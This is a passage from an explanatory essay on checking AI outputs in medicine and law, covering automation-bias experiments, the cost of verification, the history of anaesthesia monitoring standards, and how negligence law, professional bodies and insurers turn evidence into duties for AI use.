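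Looking up a citation is almost as decisive, but only for whether the case exists. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns that a real case may pass both a database search and a quick skim even though it doesn't support the point in the brief. A lawyer has to read the decision to find that out.

Readers of a summary can't recover what it leaves out. In *Law or Flaw*, Shostak, Wintz and Petkovsek (2026) randomly assigned criminal justice students to read either an excerpt from a court decision or an AI summary of it, then asked both groups the same questions. Students who read the summary couldn't answer correctly or fully because it lacked the nuance of the original.

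Doctors eventually see what happens to their patients, so they might be able to check an AI's predictions against experience. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians learn from such outcomes. In the experiment, 105 physicians saw 60 imaginary patients, half of whom an AI had labelled as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw each result immediately.

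The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both. On a real ward, outcomes arrive later and depend on many other things, so doctors would probably find it even harder to notice that a tool's predictions were wrong.

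### What a full check costs

Suppose an AI draft saves a professional 30 minutes, but a rule requires her to do a full check that takes 25 (the numbers are invented). Following the rule reduces her gain to five minutes per draft. Suppose also that one draft in 50 contains a serious error and that her check catches 80% of them. On average, she will catch one serious error per 26 hours of checking, since 25 / (0.02 × 0.8) is about 1,560 minutes. If the tool improves so that only one draft in 500 has a serious error, she will catch one per 260 hours.

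The harm from an error that injures a patient may well outweigh 260 hours of work, so the check can still be worth making. But the professional spends time on every check, while patients or clients bear much of the harm from a missed error. Even tasks that take much less than 25 minutes seem to affect what people do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help and were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort.

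Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates how long someone should check if she counts every cost, including those that fall on other people. Let κ be the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there, R the minutes it takes to fix, and c the minutes it costs later if she misses it. If the chance that the draft still contains an unnoticed error is ε, another minute of checking has a chance of about ε/κ of finding it, which would save c − R minutes. She should stop when the expected saving falls to one minute, which happens when

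ε = κ/(c − R).

With Lijo's figures of κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, this is about 0.85%. The formula does not include the tool's own error rate, so a better tool lets her stop sooner but still leaves errors in about 0.85% of her finished drafts, until the tool itself is wrong less often than that. Quicker checks do reduce this share. If links to the original notes halved the time it takes to find an error, the share would also halve.

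The same formula shows why people rarely look for omissions. If finding one takes an hour of reading instead of five minutes, ε rises to about 10%. Even a person who considers all the consequences would then not look unless more than one summary in ten left out something that would do ten hours' worth of damage. The calculation supports requiring her to check anyway only if the missing fact could do far more damage than that, as a missed transplant assessment might.

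Lawyers disagree about how often the work of checking AI output cancels the benefit of using it. In the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), the legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj suggests that any gain in efficiency requires correspondingly more checking, which often leaves AI with negligible value for research, drafting and document review. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* objects that he has no new evidence for this, and that a practice can use AI only for the work where it helps. The objection is fair, because the balance varies by task. A lawyer who needs two minutes to check a draft that saved her 30 keeps nearly all of the benefit.

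### Whether human review protects anyone

Defenders of human review can accept that people miss some errors. A professional who must answer for a decision has a reason to think about it, and she can explain it to the patient, whom she may know better than any tool does. RSNA reports that Dratsch also expects automation bias to fall when users feel accountable. A professional who makes the decision herself also keeps practising a skill she'll need when the tool is wrong or unavailable. If everyone lost that skill, no one could tell that the tool had got worse.

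Vicente and Matute's third experiment gives some support to the worry about skill. After the researchers switched the AI off, people who had used it without a warning still made errors on 24% of the pictures it used to get wrong, compared with 6% for people who had never used it. However, a trial with about 100 law students, described in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, suggests that working with AI can also teach people. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, students who used AI early in a series of legal tasks did better later on, even without it.

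Critics reply that a reviewer who can't detect an error only takes the blame for it. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research and quality, notes that human review depends on effective and consistent reviewers, which hospitals don't always have. Suppose a tool makes a serious error in 2% of cases and doctors catch one in five of those errors. Review lowers the patient's risk from 2% to 1.6%, but the doctor may now be blamed for the errors that remain. Vicente and Matute warn that unfounded faith in human oversight can make developers, companies and government agencies less accountable for the harm their tools cause. The supplier could fix the cause of an error, but it has less reason to do so if doctors take the blame.

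The reply is convincing only for some errors. It is reasonable to hold a doctor responsible for a wrong valve grade that she could have caught by opening one note, but much less reasonable to blame her for a missing transplant assessment if the hospital gave her only a few minutes to read several hundred notes.

A hospital can measure the difference with the method these experiments used. It could plant wrong values and omissions in summaries of old charts, give doctors the usual amount of time to check them, and count how many of each they catch. If doctors find 90 of 100 wrong values but only 10 of 100 omissions, the instruction to check protects patients against wrong values but does very little about omissions. Doctors who know about the test will probably look harder than usual, so they are likely to catch fewer errors on an ordinary shift.

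## How professions, insurers and courts turn evidence into duties

A hospital may find that its doctors catch wrong values in AI summaries but miss most omissions. Nobody has to act on that finding until a profession, an insurer or a court turns it into a duty. American anaesthetists created such a duty in the 1980s, based mainly on evidence from malpractice claims. The largest trial of their most important new device came later and found no clear benefit to patients.

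### Watching patients under anaesthetic

In the early 1980s anaesthetists made up 3% of the doctors at Harvard's nine teaching hospitals but accounted for over 12% of malpractice payouts. *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* (Eichhorn, 2020) describes how some anaesthetists looked the patient over about every five minutes, then went back to a crossword. A few left the room while a ventilator kept the patient breathing. Patients died or suffered brain damage because a breathing tube had gone into the gullet, or the oxygen had stopped, and nobody noticed in time.

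Harvard's malpractice insurer asked how many of these accidents were preventable, which led to a committee chaired by Eichhorn (Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues, 1987, in *From the Literature*). In 1985 the anaesthesia department began requiring a minimum level of monitoring. The department had expected resistance but met none, according to *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986).

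The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted similar standards for the whole country in October 1986. According to the APSF Newsletter, the society's committee had studied closed claims, insurers' files on finished malpractice cases, and concluded that better monitoring would do more good than any other change. The standards required a qualified person to stay in the room throughout and keep checking the patient's oxygen, breathing, circulation and temperature. The society also encouraged the use of a pulse oximeter, a finger clip that uses light to measure oxygen in the blood, but did not require one until 1989 because many hospitals lacked them in 1986.

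Both groups deliberately called these rules "standards of care" rather than guidelines. Eichhorn writes that an anaesthetist who wilfully ignored them and injured a patient would certainly lose in court.

### How good the evidence for monitoring was

Eichhorn later counted 11 major accidents due solely to anaesthesia among about a million patients at the Harvard hospitals between 1976 and 1988, only one of them after the hospitals adopted their standards in 1985. Islam and Auerbach point out in *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety* that this difference was not statistically significant. The hospitals had been having about one such accident a year, so at that rate they would have had about three in the next three years. Chance alone would produce one or none about one time in five.

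Malpractice premiums for Harvard's anaesthetists also fell, by 33% from 1988 to 1989 and by 66% from 1986 to 1991. Eichhorn regards this as a form of proof, since insurers don't cut premiums out of charity. The cuts are good evidence that accidents became rarer or less costly, but they don't show that monitoring was the reason, because anaesthetists were also getting safer drugs and better training in those years. APSF Newsletter's *Good News and Bad News on Safety* (1987), published less than a year after the national standards, already referred to several years of anecdotal evidence that mishaps were declining.

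A Danish trial then randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to have a pulse oximeter or not. Staff diagnosed low oxygen 19 times as often in patients with the device. During surgery, 12 of these patients showed signs of a poor blood supply to the heart, compared with 26 of the others. But 10% of the monitored patients and 9.4% of the others had complications after the operation, a difference that could be due to chance. Equal numbers died in hospital. In a survey, 80% of the anaesthetists said they felt more secure with the device. Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues reviewed this trial and four much smaller ones in *Does monitoring oxygen level with a pulse oximeter during and after surgery* (2014) and found no evidence that pulse oximetry improves patients' outcomes.

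However, *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* notes that none of these trials was large enough to detect an effect on deaths during or soon after surgery, which are extremely rare. The trials were also too small to detect an effect on the accidents that led to the standards. At Harvard's rate of about 11 accidents per million, the expected number among the 20,802 Danish patients would be about 0.23. By the formula used earlier for software updates, a trial would need about 1.3 million patients in each group to detect a fall from 11 accidents per million to two.

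Islam and Auerbach write that anaesthetists adopted the standards with "only speculative evidence of their benefit". The decision was still reasonable, because staying in the room and clipping a sensor to a finger required little and could hardly hurt anyone, and it was clear how they would help. The drugs in the CAST trial also had a plausible theory behind them, but they acted directly on patients' hearts, so patients could die if the theory was wrong.

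Requiring doctors to look up recent prescriptions before acting on an AI summary is a precaution like the pulse oximeter, but requiring them to follow an AI program's treatment advice is more like the drugs and should wait for a trial. Even harmless precautions take up attention, though. Islam and Auerbach cite an intensive care study in which an alarm sounded every 37 minutes and 72% of the alarms led to no change in treatment.

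### When courts overrule a profession

If a profession writes no standard, a court has to decide, after someone has been hurt, what careful use would have been. English judges start from the 1957 case of John Bolam, a psychiatric patient who suffered fractures when doctors gave him electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether to use relaxants, and Bolam lost. Under the test named after him, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have acted the same way.

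In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that such an opinion must be logically defensible, as Browne Jacobson's *Damned if they do, damned if they don't* explains. One of the Lords' examples was a doctor who had not given penicillin to a patient with infected sores. Several distinguished doctors testified that they would have done the same, but the Court of Appeal found him negligent because he could easily have avoided a grave risk. The Lords expected judges to overrule medical experts very rarely, and the family in *Bolitho* lost.

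American judges had gone further in *The T. J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932), a case about coal barges. In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug carried a radio receiver, which could have warned the crews of the storm in time to shelter in the Delaware Breakwater. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but the appeal court held the company liable even though it had followed the custom of its trade. Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*, which collects later rulings that cite the case, quotes Judge Learned Hand's reason: "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Courts long exempted doctors from this rule, but the American Law Institute's 2024 definition of medical negligence brings doctors closer to it.

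Under these cases, a judge could find it illogical to act on the valve grade in an AI summary without opening the cardiology note, even if many doctors do so. A doctor who doesn't read several hundred notes to check the summary for omissions is in a much stronger position, because most experts could give a sensible reason for not reading them all.

### Weighing costs or copying others

Hand later put the idea of reasonable care into a formula. If a precaution costs B, an accident has probability P without it, and the loss would be L, then a person who omits the precaution is negligent when

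B < P × L.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that opening the cardiology note takes $3 of a doctor's time and prevents a $200,000 injury once in 10,000 summaries. P × L is then $20, more than the $3 cost, so she should open it. Reading the whole chart costs $75 and prevents an equally bad injury once in 5,000 summaries. P × L is then $40, less than the $75 cost, so the formula does not require her to read it, even though omissions injure twice as many patients. A hospital can estimate the cost of each check, the probability of injury and the size of the loss without access to the model's internals.

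American jurors may not reason like this. *The Empirical Reasonable Person* (Jaeger, 2021) reports four experiments in which ordinary people judged whether someone had behaved reasonably. Their judgements consistently depended on what they learned about other people's behaviour and never on whether a precaution was worth its cost. *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (Jaeger, 2025) reports that later participants did give some weight to whether a precaution was worth its cost, but the probability of an accident influenced them more than the Hand formula allows.

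A jury might therefore excuse a doctor for skipping an easy, useful check if it heard that most doctors skip it, or blame one for skipping a nearly useless check that others make. Jaeger's results apply mainly to American courts, because English judges usually decide negligence cases without a jury. The results also make surveys of doctors' habits important, because a lawyer can use them to show a jury how many doctors verify AI output, even if nobody has tested whether that much checking is enough.

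### The British statement on AI

The most detailed attempt to apply English negligence law to AI is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement of July 2026, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. It is not binding (Mills & Reeve, *FutureProof*, 2026), but judges may well follow it. According to the Taskforce, English judges have directly adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts (quoted in Legal Futures, *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing to use AI*).

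The Taskforce concludes that AI needs no new liability law. A court would ask what a reasonable professional would have done in that task and situation, with help from expert witnesses and any guidance from professional bodies. The Taskforce also lists failures that could count as negligence. Most of the matching duties are ones a hospital could at least partly meet from outside the model:

| What the Taskforce expects | What a hospital could do | What could still go wrong |
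|---|---|---|
| Due diligence, especially on a new tool or an untested supplier | Ask for the developer's test results and look for independent studies | The results may come from an older version or different patients |
| Enough testing to show that the tool suits the task | Run a silent trial or check a sample of its own charts | The sample may be too small to include rare errors |
| Sufficient understanding of the tool | Teach staff what the tool is for and which mistakes it makes | Nobody can teach a mistake that nobody has found |
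| Oversight of the outputs | Require doctors to check key facts against the notes | Doctors will still miss most omissions |

The list also covers confidentiality and openness with clients. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) adds that a lawyer who tells a client they are using AI must still use it with reasonable care.

The Taskforce puts only part of the burden on the user. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the developer of a narrow tool, such as one that reads scans, may owe a duty if it should have known that errors were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to detect. If courts applied the same reasoning to chart summaries, a developer could be responsible for omissions that no busy doctor would catch. An NHS trust may also have to compensate a patient for a fault in a supplier's tool, even if the trust took all reasonable steps. It can then seek a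 contribution from the supplier.

Some patients may still get no compensation. If the doctor relied on the tool reasonably and no reasonable programmer could have predicted the error, negligence claims against both may fail. Strict product liability, which doesn't require anyone to be at fault, generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product. The Law Commission, which advises on reforming English law, is reviewing this restriction.

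A patient must also prove that the mistake caused her injury, and perhaps nobody can explain why the model made it. The Taskforce suggests that experts could experiment, for example by running the tool again with different inputs. This black-box testing would work best if the hospital had kept the original input and the supplier could still run the same version. If someone failed to keep records they should have kept, the court may interpret the remaining evidence in the patient's favour. Hospitals therefore have a legal as well as a medical reason to store their tools' outputs. Clyde & Co advise that clinicians who use a chatbot should record their prompt and why they agreed with the answer.

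### Negligence in not using AI

According to the Taskforce, a professional can also be negligent for not using AI if a competent colleague would have used it. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* gives the Taskforce's three examples: a radiologist who does without an affordable system that is extremely good at finding tumours, an auditor who doesn't use AI to look for fraud among more transactions than people could review, and a solicitor who doesn't tell a client that an AI tool could help search a huge set of documents.

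The auditor's case is the easiest to accept, because without AI nobody would examine most of the transactions. The radiologist's case depends on what "extremely effective" means. In the MASAI trial, AI-supported screening found more cancers but did not clearly reduce the number that appeared between screenings. A radiologist who declined to use AI could point to that result, and under the *Bolam* test she would not be negligent as long as a responsible body of radiologists still worked without it. A&O Shearman likewise think liability is likely only where the choice of tool could make a major difference to the outcome.

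It is also unclear how a duty to use AI could apply equally to everyone. DAC Beachcroft notes that adoption, resources and support vary within a profession. The radiologist example assumes that the system is available at a reasonable cost, which for a small hospital would have to include testing as well as the price of the system.

### What a user can understand

The Taskforce expects professionals to understand a tool well enough to explain to clients, at least "in broad terms", how it works. This can't require them to know why the model produced a particular answer. Nobody, including the developer, can reliably explain that for a large language model, so such a requirement would make every use of one negligent. That would be hard to reconcile with the Taskforce's view that a professional may be negligent for not using AI.

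A very general explanation would not be enough. Any doctor can learn to repeat that a language model produces likely text based on patterns in its training data, but that fact would not have helped her notice the missing transplant assessment in San Diego.

She would benefit more from knowing what the tool is for, which notes it reads, which errors testers have found and whether the version has changed since. An anaesthetist has some knowledge of this kind about a pulse oximeter. She knows that cold hands can spoil a reading, and she checks the patient before trusting a strange one. Mandagere reports a similar approach to programs whose workings even their developers don't know. The Taskforce expects courts to look at the data that went into such a program and at how the developers tested its outputs.

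A hospital could test this kind of understanding. It could give doctors a list of ten facts that a summary might contain and ask which ones they should look up. A doctor who names the facts that the tool often drops understands it well enough to use it more safely, even if she knows nothing about neural networks. She would need to refresh her knowledge each time the tool is updated.

### What professional bodies ask for

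In Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, the American Bar Association said that lawyers must have a reasonable understanding of what a generative AI tool can do and where it fails, but need not become experts in the technology. How much they must check depends on the tool and the task. In the association's example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts may not have to read every contract herself if she has already compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate.

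This lets local validation replace some checking of individual outputs, which is sensible because full checks take so much time. But the association doesn't specify how many contracts she should test. If she tests only 30 and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 10%. A useful standard would specify how many contracts to test, or at least an error rate that the test must rule out.

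Hill Dickinson's *Professional negligence* (2026) reports that recent British publications from the Law Society, the Civil Justice Council and the surveyors' professional body all hold professionals fully responsible for their work, whether or not they used AI. The surveyors' standard, which took effect in 2026, also requires members to record in writing how reliable they judge important AI outputs to be. This record would help a court later, but a surveyor can write it without having tested anything.

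Courts and tribunals sometimes set more specific duties after a mistake. In *Elden v Revenue and Customs Commissioners* (2026), a tax tribunal received inaccurate case summaries that AI had clearly written. It then imposed stricter verification requirements.

The Joint Commission's AI certification of June 2026 covers American hospitals, not the products they buy. A certificate could show that a hospital has people and procedures for managing AI, but not that a particular tool works there. Epic's first sepsis model missed two-thirds of cases at the University of Michigan's hospital, which had the staff to test it. A buyer would have learned more from that test than from any certificate.

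Hospitals' testing of AI tools varies a good deal. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Nong and colleagues (2025) used a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association. Among hospitals that used AI or other predictive models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with healthier finances were more likely to run such tests. The survey predates most hospitals' use of language models, so it provides little evidence about chart summaries.

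A plaintiff's lawyer could use the 61% figure to argue that testing is now customary. The hospital's lawyer could reply that many respectable hospitals don't test. That reply might succeed under *Bolam*, unless the judge found it illogical to rely on an untested tool. Under Hand's reasoning, a court could find the hospital negligent even if testing were much less common.

### What insurers know and what they charge for

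Insurers helped create the anaesthesia standards. They held files on many accidents from different hospitals, so they could see patterns that no single doctor could. They also had a financial stake in safer practice and rewarded it with lower premiums. In New Jersey, where standards took effect in August 1989, one insurer expected claims to fall further because anaesthetists were following the standards (APSF Newsletter's *Insurance Premiums Cut in New Jersey*).

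Insurers have much less evidence on AI, since few cases have reached the courts. Most policies were written before the current wave of adoption, according to Browne Jacobson's *AI liability in healthcare*. Some insurers now expressly cover or exclude AI-related harm, but many policies don't mention it, so doctors may not know whether they are covered. Clyde & Co call this "silent AI" and advise insurers to review their wording.

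An exclusion protects the insurer but gives the doctor no guidance on how to use a tool carefully. A condition of cover could provide some. An insurer might cover AI summaries only if the hospital stores every output, tests each new version on 300 charts and requires doctors to open the source of any result they act on. A hospital that wanted cover would have to meet these terms, whatever its competitors did. Badly chosen conditions could do harm. If cover depended on verifying every statement in every summary, doctors would probably break the rule on busy days and lose their cover when they most needed it.

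Insurers will also need time to find out which conditions reduce claims. Suppose 2% of insured doctors face a claim each year, and a good set of checks would lower this to 1.5%. By the formula used for the anaesthesia trial, an insurer would need to follow about 10,800 doctors with the checks and as many without them for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large insurer could manage this, but claims often arrive years after the injury, by which time the hospital may have replaced the tool several times. The insurer would also have to record whether the doctor used AI in each case. Most omissions would never appear in its files, because a patient can't make a claim about a missing fact that nobody traced to the summary.

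### When a duty is hard to undo

A weak custom can reinforce itself when courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care. If most doctors only glance at AI summaries, a responsible body of medical opinion may support glancing, and jurors who hear that it is normal may find it reasonable. Doctors then have less reason to check carefully, and later surveys will show that glancing is even more common. *Bolitho* and *The T. J. Hooper* allow courts to find a common practice negligent, but only after an injury, and only if the patient can afford to sue.

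A duty that comes too early can also prevent the research that would test it. Eichhorn writes that a trial of the monitoring standards would have been unethical because it would have needed a group without monitoring. Islam and Auerbach also doubt that future studies could leave out standard monitoring. This may not matter much for a sensor on a finger. But if courts begin to treat AI-supported screening as compulsory, researchers may find it hard to run the trial that would show whether it causes overdiagnosis. Professions that want to know should run such trials before the duty is settled.

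Vendors can also shape the standard. They write the instructions, choose the default settings and often supply the training, so many users learn what normal use looks like from the company that sells the tool. A&O Shearman note that a developer's liability may shrink if a commercial user ignored the instructions or warnings supplied with the system. A vendor that tells doctors to verify everything against the full chart therefore gains some legal protection, even though it knows they bought the tool because they don't have time to read the chart. Courts could limit this protection by asking whether an instruction was practical to follow before they reduce a developer's liability.

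The anaesthetists avoided some of these problems because they wrote the standards themselves and mostly described what a person must do, such as staying in the room. They also allowed exceptions and planned for revisions. Eichhorn thinks the society is highly unlikely ever to issue another detailed "standard of care", partly because the legal consequences are so great. It now publishes practice parameters, which lawyers for injured patients tend to treat as standards anyway. These parameters are based on long reviews of the evidence, which would have difficulty keeping up with a tool that changes every month.
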